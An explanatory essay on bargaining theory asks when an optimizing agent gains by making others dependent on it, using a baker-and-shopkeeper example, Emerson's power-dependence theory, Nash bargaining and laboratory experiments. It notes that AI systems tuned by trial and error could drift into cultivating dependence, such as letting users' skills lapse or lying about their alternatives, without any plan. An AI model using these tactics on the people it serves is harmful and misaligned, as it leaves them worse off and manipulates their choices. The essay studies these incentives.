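# Do optimizing agents gain by making others dependent on them?

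## What does it mean to cultivate another party's dependence?

An optimizing agent is a person, firm or computer program that chooses actions by how well they serve some objective. It usually needs something from others, such as a sale, a permission or a return visit, and the terms it gets depend partly on what each party could do instead. An agent cultivates another party's dependence when it acts so that the other's alternatives get worse, or lets them get worse because it gains from that. The idea comes from the sociology of power and the study of bargaining, and it applies to AI systems that negotiate with people or serve them every day.

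Suppose a baker supplies bread to a village shop. A day's delivery is worth $100 to the shopkeeper and costs the baker $40 to make. If they stopped trading, the shopkeeper could buy part-baked loaves from a wholesaler and finish them in an old oven, which would earn her $25 a day. The baker could sell the same bread from a market stall and make a $15 profit. So he will not accept less than $55 for a delivery (the $40 it costs him plus the $15 he could make at the stall), and she will not pay more than $75. Any price between those limits leaves both better off than if they stopped trading.

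The baker can seek a higher price in two ways. He can look for more customers. A café whose business would earn him $25 a day raises the lowest price he would accept from $55 to $65. Or he can pay the wholesaler to keep her van out of the village. The shopkeeper could then sell only packaged bread, which would earn her $5 a day, so the most she would pay the baker for a delivery rises from $75 to $95. This shifts the range of possible prices in the baker's favor, even though his bread is the same and he has no new customer. How much he gains depends on how he and the shopkeeper bargain.

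A party's *fallback* is what it gets without a deal with this particular partner, and there are two kinds. The shopkeeper's *disagreement payoff* is the $5 a day she makes selling packaged bread while she and the baker are still arguing and no bread arrives. Her *outside option* is the $25 she gets if she gives up on the baker and goes to the wholesaler. The *surplus* is the value of a deal beyond the sum of both parties' fallbacks. Each delivery creates $60 and the two outside options add up to $40, so the surplus is $20, which is also the width of the price range.

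*Dependence* is how much a party would lose without a given partner. At a price of $65 the shopkeeper keeps $35, and losing the baker would cost her $10 a day. Once the wholesaler has gone, losing the baker would cost her $30 a day, though the bread and its price are the same. The pair still create $60 a day between them, and the surplus doubles to $40 only because the shopkeeper has less to fall back on.

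### Emerson's theory of power and dependence

The standard account of how dependence turns into power comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something a person simply has. The same man may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so calling him powerful means little until one adds over whom. Emerson placed power in the relation instead. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and he argued that this equals B's dependence on A:

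P_ab = D_ba

Likewise, B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. B's dependence on A rises with what Emerson called B's motivational investment in the goals that A controls, and it falls with the availability of those goals outside the relation. He noted that these two variables closely resemble demand and supply. In his economic example, a home builder who needs a loan depends more on the loan agency the more he wants the house, and less the more easily he can raise the money elsewhere. The difficulty or expense of using an alternative also matters, so a wholesaler an hour's drive away is a poorer alternative than one across the street. A's power is a potential, so it exists even if A never makes a demand.

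Because each party's power rests on the other party's dependence, both can gain power at once. *Power Processes in Bargaining* (Lawler, 1992) gives the example of two nations that gradually become each other's exclusive providers of valued commodities. Each gains power over the other, but neither necessarily gains an advantage. When a baker makes the shopkeeper more dependent on him, that does not make him less dependent on her.

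Emerson left the exact formula to be settled by experiment, and the choice matters. A version from a 1980 book by Samuel Bacharach and Edward Lawler divides the value of the deal by the value of the best alternative. Kim, Pinkley and Fragale (2005), in *Power Dynamics in Negotiation*, tested that ratio on a simple case. One negotiator values the deal at 110 and her alternative at 100, while the other values the deal at 220 and his alternative at 200. The ratio is 1.1 for both, so by this formula they are equally powerful and should split the combined 330 evenly, at 165 each. But the second negotiator would refuse, because his alternative is worth 200. Kim and colleagues instead define A's power as the value of A's own alternative plus the gap between what B gets from dealing with A and what B gets elsewhere. In the baker's case, the café improves his own alternative and the wholesaler's absence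 widens the shopkeeper's gap, so his two moves affect separate terms of the sum.

Emerson expected unequal relations to be unstable because the stronger party tends to use its advantage, which gives the weaker party a reason to change the relation. His scheme allows exactly four *balancing operations*, and the shopkeeper could try any of them. She can withdraw by caring less about selling fresh bread. She can cultivate other sources by inviting a second baker into the village. She can make the baker care more about her business. Emerson thought people usually do this by granting status, since many recipients value prestige highly and it is easy to give; she might put the baker's name over the door. Or she can join the café and the other shops in a buying club, so that the baker has nobody else to sell to.

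That last operation takes alternatives away from the stronger party, and Emerson's historical example is the organisation of labour. Both the weak and the strong can therefore use this tactic, and it is not sinister in itself. Emerson also distinguished all four operations from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving way hurts less. A shopkeeper who decides that she never much enjoyed choosing her own stock will feel better about the baker's demands, but she will be just as dependent as before.

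### The tactics open to a bargainer

Emerson presented the four operations as ways to restore balance, but a party can also use the same variables to gain an advantage. Lawler reads the early theory this way, treating each component of dependence as a target for tactical action. Kim and colleagues collect the resulting tactics from Emerson, Bacharach and Lawler, and several other writers, and illustrate them with examples from the job market. The table shows these examples alongside the baker's.

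| Tactic | Job applicant, from Kim and colleagues | Baker | Whose dependence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve one's own fallback | Gets an offer from another employer | Finds a café to supply | His own falls |
| Worsen the counterpart's fallback | Dissuades others from applying | Pays the wholesaler to stay away | The shopkeeper's rises |
| Value the counterpart's offer less | Loses interest in the job | Decides he can live without the village trade | His own falls |
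| Raise the value of one's own offer | Takes classes to improve technical skills | Bakes better bread | The shopkeeper's rises |

*Acquiring options* includes improving one's own fallback and widening the set of outcomes one can reach. Only worsening the counterpart's fallback counts as cultivating dependence. Baking better bread makes the shopkeeper more dependent in Emerson's sense, but it does not worsen her fallback.

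Cultivating dependence differs from threatening to leave and from coercion. Lawler points out that threatening to leave uses power that already exists, whereas developing an alternative changes the power relation itself. He also distinguishes dependence, which works through the benefits a party would forgo, from coercion, which works through additional damage that someone inflicts. For example, a baker who threatens to break a shopkeeper's windows has power over her, but he has not made her need his bread.

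Limited evidence suggests that weakening the other side's alternatives may not be the first tactic bargainers think of. Bacharach and Lawler (1981), in *Power and Tactics in Bargaining*, described a pay dispute in a clothing store to 528 undergraduates and asked how likely each side was to use each of four tactics. A threat to leave draws on one's own alternatives. Conflict avoidance, or dropping the matter, depends on caring little about the outcome. A coalition with others in the same position weakens the opponent's alternatives, because an employer cannot easily replace a whole staff. Self-enhancement means persuading the opponent that one's work deserves the money.

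The descriptions varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much each side cared. When the employee's chance of finding a better job rose from 10 to 90 percent, the rated likelihood of a threat to quit rose from 2.66 to 4.91 on a nine-point scale. A coalition should have been more attractive to the employee when the employer could easily hire a replacement, but the ratings barely changed (4.83 when replacements were scarce, 4.73 when they were plentiful). The students predicted each side's tactics from that side's own dependence and largely ignored the other side's.

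They could also take the other party's situation into account. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Power Dependence in Individual Bargaining*, Lawler and Bacharach (1979) asked 1,056 students how useful it would be for an employee to try to influence the employer over a raise. The students rated the attempt most useful when the employee had many alternatives and the employer had few, as Emerson's theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, they also rated it more useful when the employee badly wanted the raise. Both studies record what students expected in an imaginary dispute, so they are weak evidence about real negotiators. They are even weaker evidence about a program that searches through its available actions and has no particular reason to start with its own situation.

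Bacharach and Lawler also point out that the quality of the alternatives matters, and that their number matters only so far as it improves the odds of finding a good one. This limits the tactic, because if three equally good wholesalers served the village, the baker would gain almost nothing by paying off two of them.

### Better service, fewer alternatives, lost skill

Suppose the shopkeeper would lose $30 a day without the baker. We can't tell from that figure alone whether he has harmed her, because quite different histories could have led to it.

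Perhaps he has improved his bread, so that a delivery is now worth $120 to her. At the old price of $65 she keeps $55, while buying from the wholesaler would still leave her $25. She depends on him more because his bread is better. This fits one of the paradoxes in *Power Dependence and Power Paradoxes in Bargaining* (1986), that "power is based on giving".

The shopkeeper keeps $35 with him and would have $5 without him, because he has removed her alternative, perhaps by paying off the wholesaler.

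Dependence can also come from a lost skill or habit. The wholesaler may still call every week, but the shopkeeper stopped using her oven because the baker delivers finished loaves, and the assistant who knew how to work it has left. She can no longer use the wholesaler's part-baked loaves. Without the baker, she would be selling packaged bread at $5 a day, even though the market looks as competitive as ever.

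All three histories produce a dependence of $30, but they affect her differently. Better bread does not lower what she can fall back on. The baker may raise his price, and above $85 she would keep less than the $35 she had to begin with, but he cannot push her below $25 without losing her to the wholesaler. Paying off the wholesaler leaves her worse off even if the price never changes, because a broken-down van would now reduce her to $5 a day.

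The cold oven is harder to judge. While the deal lasts, she saves fuel and a wage, and she may have made a sensible trade. People often let skills go when something else does the job for them. She is worse off if those savings are less than what she loses when the baker raises his price or closes. She is most likely to misjudge this when the skill fades slowly and she has no reason to ask how hard it would be to get back. If the baker sees the oven rusting, could easily warn her, and keeps quiet because he benefits from her helplessness, his silence also counts as cultivating dependence.

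In practice these sources of dependence overlap. The baker's better bread takes trade from the wholesaler until the wholesaler's delivery round no longer pays, and because the loaves arrive finished, the shopkeeper stops using her own oven. A relation can begin with a plain improvement and end with the shopkeeper having nowhere else to go, and the baker may not have done anything objectionable on any single day. The shopkeeper's dependence can rise in all of these cases, so finding out whether she has been harmed requires tracking her fallback over time.

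She can also be wrong about her fallback. If the baker tells her, falsely, that the wholesaler is going bankrupt, she will bargain as if her fallback were $5, even though she could still get $25. Kim and colleagues expect advantages of this kind to be unstable and fairly short-lived, because she can still discover her real alternatives.

### Incentive, intention and by-product

A counterpart's fallback can drop for different reasons. An agent has an *incentive* to lower it if a lower fallback would better serve the agent's objective. The incentive depends on the objective and the circumstances, and it exists whether or not anyone acts on it. A sales manager at the bakery whose bonus depends on the price per loaf would earn more if the wholesaler stopped calling. She has this incentive even if she is too scrupulous to act on it or has never heard of the wholesaler.

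An *intention* also requires the agent to choose an action in order to lower the other party's fallback. The baker has this intention when he works out what the shopkeeper would pay with no other supplier and then bribes the wholesaler to stop supplying the shop.

Suppose instead that the baker hires the only delivery driver in the district, simply because he needs a driver. The wholesaler cannot find another and drops the village from her round. The shopkeeper's fallback worsens as much as it did with the envelope, but as a *by-product* of the hire. The useful test is whether the baker would have done the same if it had made no difference to the shopkeeper's alternatives, and here he would have.

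Power can shift without anyone intending it. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with, until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two playmates slowly comes to dominate the child with one, and Emerson expects this to happen without any of them necessarily "understanding" it.

Dependence can also be neither intended nor a mere by-product, and this case matters a good deal for machines. Say the baker tries a different delivery arrangement every month and keeps whichever earns the most. Delivering finished loaves earns the most, partly because shopkeepers who no longer use their own ovens stop haggling. He never planned that, and he may sincerely believe that his customers just like the convenience. Yet if the shopkeepers had kept their fallback, the arrangement would have earned less, and he might well have dropped it. Computer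 systems that adjust themselves by trial and error towards a higher score can arrive at such arrangements in the same way, so finding no plan inside one of them would not show that the incentive had no influence on its behaviour.

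## When does weakening the other side's fallback raise one's own share?

Paying off the wholesaler raises the shopkeeper's maximum price for a delivery from $75 to $95. The baker profits only if the actual price also rises, which it might not. The shopkeeper would like to keep paying $65, and at that price the baker still does better than at his market stall. For years economists attributed such outcomes to a vague "bargaining ability", according to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). More exact theories have since replaced that phrase. One implies that the wholesaler's departure is worth $10 a day to the baker, while another implies that it may be worth nothing.

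### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) described a bargain by the set of outcomes two people could reach together and the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs they receive if they do not cooperate. He measured outcomes in utility, a number that shows how strongly a person prefers one outcome, or gamble between outcomes, to another. He assumed that both people are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's wishes.

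Nash wrote down conditions that a sensible agreement should meet, rather than describing offers and counter-offers. No other available agreement should be better for both people. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Ruling out agreements they would not have chosen should not change their choice. Changing the units of utility should not change it either, since those units are arbitrary. Nash proved that the only agreement that meets all these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point.

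When the parties are dividing money, and each values an extra dollar the same no matter how many they already have, the rule gives both the same profit over their fallbacks. The baker and the shopkeeper then settle on $65, the middle of their range. Once the wholesaler is gone, the middle moves to $75. The café would have moved it to $70.

Later economists dropped the assumption of equal skill by giving each party a weight. Suppose an agent A and its counterpart B can divide a sum S, with disagreement payoffs d_A and d_B. A's bargaining weight is α, and B's is 1 − α. A's payoff x is then the number that maximises

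(x − d_A)^α × (S − x − d_B)^(1 − α)

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

α / (x − d_A) = (1 − α) / (S − x − d_B)

and solving for x gives

x = d_A + α(S − d_A − d_B)

A gets its fallback plus a share α of the surplus. Collecting the terms shows what each fallback contributes:

x = αS + (1 − α)d_A − αd_B

Taking one dollar off B's fallback gains A α dollars, and adding one dollar to A's own fallback gains A 1 − α dollars. The second gain is less than a full dollar because raising A's fallback also shrinks the surplus, and A loses its share α of that reduction. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, point out that the two effects add up to one whatever the weights are, so an agent that has more to gain by one route has less to gain by the other.

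Take a sum of $100, with a fallback of $10 for A and $40 for B. The surplus is $50.

| | A's payoff when α = 0.5 | A's payoff when α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $35 | $50 |
| A raises its own fallback from $10 to $20 | $40 | $52 |
| A cuts B's fallback from $40 to $30 | $40 | $58 |

Equal bargainers gain as much from improving their own fallback as from damaging the other side's by the same amount. For a strong bargainer with a weight of 0.8, damaging B's fallback is worth four times as much as an equal improvement in its own. For a weak bargainer with a weight of 0.2, the ratio is reversed, so it should spend its effort on finding other partners. Binmore and his co-authors note that when only one side makes offers, that side has all the bargaining power. Its weight is 1, so it gains nothing from improving its own fallback and a full dollar from every dollar it takes off B's.

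The table compares changes of equal size, but one may cost more than the other. A bargainer with a weight of 0.5 will choose the cheaper change, while one with a weight of 0.8 will damage the counterpart's fallback even if that costs up to four times as much per dollar as improving its own. The sum is also fixed at $100 here, but a counterpart who expects a poor bargain may put less into the relationship or refuse to enter it.

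The two payoffs always add up to $100, so any gain for A is a loss for B, whether A improves its own fallback or weakens B's. At equal weights, B's share drops from $65 to $60 either way. If the deal later falls through, B still has $40 if A only improved its own fallback, but $30 if A weakened B's.

Sometimes the tactic also has no effect. If B could get $95 elsewhere and A could get $10, no division of $100 would satisfy both, so they would not make a deal. Cutting B's fallback to $90 still leaves no surplus to share. A gains only if B's fallback drops below $90.

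The formula treats the bargaining weight and the fallbacks as independent, so an agent can change one without changing the other. The economist József Sákovics and a co-author link them in a theory where the agreement depends on how an open conflict between the parties would turn out, and the same underlying power shapes both the fallbacks and the division. If that is right, the agents that gain most from damaging a counterpart's fallback may often be the ones best able to do it.

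### Bargains over goods, and bargains among several parties

Many bargains are over things that can't be divided like money. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Under Nash's solution, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill keeps his box and Jack keeps his hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5.

Now suppose that Jack's fallback drops by one unit, perhaps because he would have to pay to store his things if no swap took place. On Nash's figures Bill gains nothing from this, though he would gain half a unit in a bargain over money. Letting Bill keep the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, is the way to shift value to him with the least loss to Jack per unit gained. But the product of their gains is 12 × 6 = 72 under the original swap and 14 × 5 = 70 if Bill keeps the ball, so the swap stays as it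 was. If Jack's fallback drops by two units, the best agreement gives Bill an even chance of keeping the ball, and that chance is worth one unit to him.

So the size of the effect depends on what the parties can exchange, but its direction is more dependable. In *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, Thomson (1987) proved that if the set of possible agreements stays fixed, a party never loses from an increase in its own disagreement payoff under Nash's solution or two of its best-known rivals. The egalitarian solution gives everyone an equal gain over the disagreement point, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (1975) makes gains proportional to the most that each party could hope for.

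For two parties, this determines the direction of both routes. Each solution picks an agreement that the two cannot both improve on, so whatever helps B cannot also help A. A therefore never loses when B's fallback gets worse, whatever agreements are possible.

With three or more parties, the result is weaker. Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, reports Thomson's further finding that under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a rise in one party's fallback can also benefit another party. Bossert connects this with a "transfer paradox", in which one party's fallback improves and another's gets worse, yet the first party loses or the second gains. An agent that took a rival's options for itself could therefore, in principle, end up worse off.

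The paradox cannot occur under the egalitarian solution. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) shows that, given some further conditions, only weighted versions of that solution make every party's payoff strictly fall whenever anyone else's fallback rises.

Even where nothing paradoxical happens, weakening another party's fallback is less attractive when there are more bargainers. Suppose n equal bargainers divide a sum of money, and each gets its own fallback plus 1/n of the surplus. Raising one's own fallback by a dollar then gains (n − 1)/n of a dollar, while lowering someone else's by a dollar gains only 1/n of a dollar. With three parties, the gains are 67 and 33 cents. With ten, they are 90 and 10 cents, and each of the eight bystanders also gains 10 cents from the attack. The two tactics are therefore equally valuable only when there are two parties.

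Voting rules can reverse even the basic effect. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) studied groups whose negotiations may break down after any failed round, leaving each member with a set payoff. If everyone must agree, a member with a better breakdown payoff always expects more from the bargaining. If fewer votes are enough, a member's expected payoff either falls as its breakdown payoff rises, or rises at first and then falls. According to the University of Nottingham's summary of the study, the others leave out a member with a good fallback because they would have to offer it more to win its support. Damaging that member's fallback could reduce the offer it requires and get it into more coalitions, which might leave it better off.

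### Giving up one's own fallback to damage the other's

Nash's 1950 theory covered only cases in which neither person could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so it did not cover a baker who can drive off the wholesaler. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can threaten each other.

In the extended model each party begins by announcing what it will do if they fail to agree, and the announcement binds it. The two announcements together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there as in the original theory. When they are equally strong and are dividing money, A's payoff is

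x = (S + d_A − d_B) / 2

Only the difference between the two fallbacks matters, so A does not need a good fallback as long as B's is worse. In the example with $100, A could give up $5 of its own fallback to reduce B's by $15. A's fallback would then be $5 and B's $25, and A's payoff would rise from $35 to $40. B's payoff would fall by the same $5, and both would be worse off than before if they failed to agree.

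The baker might do this by giving the wholesaler his market stall on condition that she stops coming to the village. His fallback drops from $15 to nothing, and the shopkeeper's drops from $25 to $5. With equal bargaining weights, the price rises from $65 to $67.50. The baker makes more money despite giving up his only other outlet, as long as the shopkeeper keeps buying.

With unequal weights, A gains whenever α times B's loss exceeds (1 − α) times its own. If α is 0.8, A gains by giving up anything less than $4 of its own fallback to reduce B's by $1. Giving up $5 to reduce B's by $15 would raise A's payoff by $11, compared with $5 under equal weights.

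B can make an announcement too. The two parties' interests are directly opposed at this stage, because any change in the disagreement point that helps one hurts the other. Nash proved that there is always an equilibrium, a pair of announcements that neither party would want to change alone, and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement. In the money case, A chooses its announcement to make d_A − d_B as large as possible, and B chooses its own to make it as small as possible. An agent considering an attack therefore has to allow for what its counterpart could do in return.

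The theory depends heavily on the announcements being binding. A party would often rather not carry out its threat, because doing so hurts it too, and a counterpart who knows this can ignore the threat. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubts about how often people can commit themselves in this way. Cultivating dependence partly escapes the problem, because it changes the fallback beforehand. The baker has already driven the wholesaler away, so the shopkeeper does not have to believe that he would. But this requires actually doing the damage, which a party whose threat works never has to do.

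### Why an outside option may carry no weight

All the calculations so far treat the counterpart's alternative as its disagreement payoff. The main objection is that an alternative a party can use only by leaving the negotiation is not a disagreement payoff. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) derives Nash's solution from explicit models of haggling, and its approach gives such outside options a much smaller role.

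The haggling follows a procedure that Rubinstein had analysed in 1982. One party proposes a division. The other accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-proposal, and they go on taking turns. Delay is costly: for two equally patient parties, suppose a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. The proposer should offer just enough to make waiting pointless. If whoever proposes can expect to get x out of $100, a party that refuses today will be the proposer tomorrow and get x then, which is worth 0.9x today. The proposer must therefore leave 0.9x on the table:

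100 − x = 0.9x

The proposer gets about $52.60 and the responder about $47.40. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches $50 each.

Now suppose the responder can also leave after refusing any offer and take $30 elsewhere. The division does not change, because staying is worth $47.40 to her and the proposer can disregard any threat to leave. If she could get $60 elsewhere, she would leave unless the proposer gave her $60, but he would not have to give her more. Under this *outside-option principle*, an outside option sets a lower limit on what a party will accept, and has no effect when the party would get more than that anyway.

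The two ways of treating B's alternative lead to quite different advice for A. In this table, two equally strong parties bargain over $100 in very short rounds. Neither gets anything while they bargain, except in the middle column, where B gets its alternative.

| B's alternative | A's payoff if B receives it during the dispute | A's payoff if B must leave to get it |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $20 | $40 |
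| $50 | $25 | $50 |
| $40 | $30 | $50 |
| $20 | $40 | $50 |
| $0 | $50 | $50 |

In the middle column, each $10 cut from B's alternative gains A $5. In the right-hand column, the first $10 cut gains A the full $10, and further cuts gain A nothing. An agent in the right-hand case has a strong reason to damage the other side's alternative if it is very good, but no reason to damage a mediocre one.

The same distinction determines whether the baker gains from his bribe. Suppose that while they argue, the baker earns nothing, because the market rents out stalls by the season, and the shopkeeper earns $5 a day from packaged bread. Equal bargainers would split the remaining $55 and agree on a price of $67.50, leaving her $32.50 a day. The wholesaler's bread would earn her only $25, so she would not leave for it, and the baker gains nothing by paying the wholesaler to stay away.

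But the wholesaler may be willing to sell her loaves on any morning when the baker's do not arrive. Then she makes $25 a day during the dispute, and the price is only $57.50. Getting rid of the wholesaler would raise it to $67.50. This increase depends on her being able to buy from the wholesaler without giving up on the baker.

A negotiation can also collapse because of some outside event before either party chooses to leave. The survey by Binmore and colleagues shows how to combine this risk with the cost of delay. If breakdown comes at a rate λ, would leave party i with b_i, and the party discounts the future at a rate ρ_i, the payoff that counts as its disagreement payoff is

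q_i = λb_i / (λ + ρ_i)

When breakdown is a much greater worry than delay, q_i is close to b_i and Nash's original account is right. When delay is the greater worry, q_i is close to what the party gets during the dispute, which is zero in this formula. If the two rates are equal, q_i is half of b_i. A $10 cut in what B would have after a breakdown then lowers B's disagreement payoff by $5 and raises an equal bargainer's share by $2.50.

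In these models, bargaining weight can also come from patience. When only delay matters and the rounds are short, A's weight is B's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. If A discounts at 1 percent a year and B at 4 percent, A's weight is 0.8, and without outside options B would get only $20 of the $100. An outside option of $60 would therefore protect B far more than it would protect a party as patient as A, and A would gain $40 by cutting it to $20. A's own outside option would need to be worth more than $80 to make any difference. The principle limits when an agent gains by damaging the other side's outside option, but a patient agent gains in a wider range of cases.

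Payoffs during the dispute can greatly affect the split. In another version of the model, each party pays a fixed cost for every round without agreement. Suppose that A makes the first offer and loses $2 a round while B loses $1. A then gets just $1 of the $100. If A can raise B's cost to $3 a round, A gets all of it. Real disputes shouldn't be expected to swing so sharply, but the example shows that an agent with nothing to gain from closing off a counterpart's exits might still gain a good deal by raising the counterpart's cost for each round of disagreement.

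The principle is sensitive to small changes in the rules. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to keep it. Avner Shaked instead let a party leave after the other side refused its offer, as in markets where people make quick binding deals by telephone. A caller can then present an offer as final. The other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the theory no longer predicts a single outcome. Binmore and his co-authors also found it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, using a somewhat different model, had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

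Taking away a seller's outside option could help the seller when the buyer has private information. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer wants the good. A buyer with a low valuation can show it by taking a long time to reply. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, slow replies become risky and work less well as a signal. Buyers with a high valuation then have less reason to accept at once, and the seller can end up worse off for having the option.

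### Experiments and wages

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested both theories in the laboratory with real money. The conventional method uses the outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, so it predicts a different division for every value of the option. The alternating-offers model predicts that an option has no effect unless the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. The second prediction performed well compared with the first. This result supports the right-hand column of the table for alternatives that a party can use only by leaving the negotiation.

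Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich studied the other kind of fallback, which the parties receive if they run out of chances to agree. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), people bargained repeatedly against changing opponents. Both players knew the disagreement payoffs, which were random and unequal and varied from game to game. Some pairs played a demand game, in which each player names an amount once and both get their disagreement payoffs if the amounts add up to too much. Others could make and accept proposals freely.

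Nash's solution predicts that a player gains 50 cents for each dollar added to their own fallback payoff and loses 50 cents for each dollar added to the opponent's. The subjects responded to both changes about half as much as predicted. At that rate, taking $10 off an opponent's fallback payoff would be worth about $2.50 instead of $5. The shortfall appeared under both procedures and in early and late rounds, and it persisted when the stakes changed moderately. Risk aversion could not explain it, but a simple model in which people also care about the opponent's payoff could explain the main results.

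Other experiments suggest that this happens because many people treat an equal split of the whole sum as the natural agreement, whatever the fallbacks. Anbarci and Feltovich describe an early experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which one player could have had roughly 80 percent of the total without an agreement. A substantial number of pairs still divided the money equally, so the favoured player accepted much less than she could have had by refusing. These players bargained face to face and had to sign a record of their agreement together, which may have made it awkward to insist on more.

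In their 2017 experiment Anbarci and Feltovich tried to weaken the pull of the equal split. Players earned their disagreement payoffs by doing a simple, repetitive task, so that a strong position would look deserved. About a quarter of the time, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half of the total. That player could accept an equal split only by losing money. The results depended on both the position and the procedure:

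| | Neither fallback exceeds half the total | One fallback exceeds half the total |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous demand each | Response far below the prediction | Larger response, still well below the prediction |
| Free exchange of proposals until time runs out | Larger response than with single demands, below the prediction | Response about as large as predicted |

Exchanging proposals freely made it easier for players to settle on an unequal split. When each player can make only one demand, asking for more than half risks getting no deal, and half is the safest guess about what the opponent will ask for.

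In this experiment, players responded as fully as Nash's formula predicts only when an equal split was ruled out and they had time to talk. Cutting a counterpart's fallback from $70 to $60 out of $100 should therefore raise one's share by about as much as the formula predicts. Cutting it from $40 to $30 should raise one's share by less, because many pairs would have agreed on something close to half in either case. The outside-option principle predicts a similar pattern, in which a mediocre fallback has no effect because nobody would leave for it. In the laboratory, such a fallback has little effect because people have an idea of what is fair, or expect their opponent to have one.

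The distinction matters when one side is a program. The logic of credible threats applies to any bargainer that can work it out, but a preference for equal shares limits how far an agent exploits a weak fallback only as long as the agent has that preference or its counterpart insists on it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantities to test language models, scoring each negotiator by its share of the surplus over both sides' fallbacks.

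Wages could provide a test outside the laboratory. Economists often model a worker and an employer as dividing what the job produces, with unemployment as the worker's fallback. A more generous unemployment benefit should then raise pay even for people who keep their jobs. If the two have equal bargaining power, each extra dollar of benefit would add 50 cents to the wage.

In their survey, Binmore and his co-authors call this way of modelling wages commonplace, but they argue that the relevant payoffs in a wage dispute are the ones both sides receive during a strike. A worker who expects more from staying than from unemployment cannot credibly threaten to quit, so a change in unemployment benefit should not affect her wage. If wages stayed the same when benefits changed, that would count against the version of Nash's model in which unemployment is the disagreement point. It would not confirm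 that wages come from alternating offers, because wages would also stay the same if employers set pay by fixed scales and hardly bargained with individuals. Unemployment is also a rather poor alternative. A worker with a good offer from another firm might really leave, so an employer who could make that offer disappear might still profit from doing so.

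## When is a dependent partner worth more than a partner with alternatives?

An employer who could make a worker's outside offer disappear would pay her less this year. Next year she might put less effort into learning his firm's machines, and people who heard what he had done might apply elsewhere. The earlier calculations left out such reactions because they fixed the value of the deal in advance and mostly assumed that damaging a partner's fallback had no drawbacks for the agent doing it. Without those two assumptions, a partner with alternatives can be worth more than a dependent one.

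### What each dollar buys

Under Nash's formula, A gains α dollars for every dollar it takes off B's fallback and 1 − α dollars for every dollar it adds to its own. Suppose these changes cost A c_B and c_A per dollar. Weakening B is the better purchase when

α / c_B > (1 − α) / c_A

and it is worth doing at all only if α is greater than c_B.

This comparison assumes the deal is certain. Suppose instead that it happens with probability q, and that otherwise both parties get their fallbacks. Damage to B's fallback helps A only if there is a deal, so a dollar of damage is worth qα to A. A dollar added to A's own fallback is worth 1 − α if they agree and a full dollar if they don't, which averages 1 − qα. For equal bargainers with an 80 percent chance of agreement, a dollar of damage to B's fallback is worth 40 cents to A, and a dollar added to A's own is worth 60 cents. Even with a bargaining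 weight of 0.8, A should prefer improving its own fallback, at equal cost, unless the chance of a deal is above 62.5 percent.

The value of the deal may change too. If B responds to each lost dollar of fallback by doing things that reduce S by s dollars, A's net gain per dollar of damage is

α(1 − s) − c_B

When s is greater than 1, A loses no matter how strong it is or how few resources the damage takes. But s could be negative if a party with no alternatives works harder at its only relationship.

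### The supplier who stays away

Suppose B can make parts for A, but must first spend $60 on equipment. B could instead use the equipment to serve other customers, which would earn it $40. The parts are worth $100 to the pair, A's fallback is $10, and they split equally whatever is left after each gets its fallback. B expects its $40 plus half of the remaining $50, or $65. It buys the equipment and gains $5, and A gets $35.

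Now suppose A can cut B's fallback to $10 after B buys the equipment, perhaps by changing the design so the machines no longer suit anyone else.

| | B's fallback | B's share of the deal | Does B buy the equipment? | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot touch B's fallback | $40 | $65 | Yes | $35 |
| A can cut it to $10, and B does not foresee this | $10 | $50 | Yes, and loses $10 | $50 |
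| A can cut it to $10, and B foresees this | $10 | $50 | No | $10 |
| A can cut it to $30 and no further | $30 | $60 | Just | $40 |

If B looks ahead, A's ability to harm B costs A $25, even though A never uses it. A promise would not help much, because A gains $15 by breaking it once B has spent the money. A would most like to cut B's fallback to $30, which leaves B just willing to come, but B has no reason to believe that A would stop there. B stays away if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that A will cut the fallback to $10.

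No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the parties have to bargain again after one of them has invested. The investor has paid the whole cost but receives only part of the return, and therefore tends to invest too little. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published the standard model in 1986, and Hart later developed it with John Moore. In their theory, ownership matters because the owner of a machine can take it elsewhere if the talks fail.

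This problem is smaller when B can use the investment elsewhere. Say B could spend another $10 on training, which would add $16 to the value of the deal. B would get only half of that, so it would not invest. If the same training also added $8 to what B could earn from other customers, B would get $12 of the $16 and would invest. A would get the other $4 without paying for the training. A would also lose this gain if it closed off the outside uses of B's skills.

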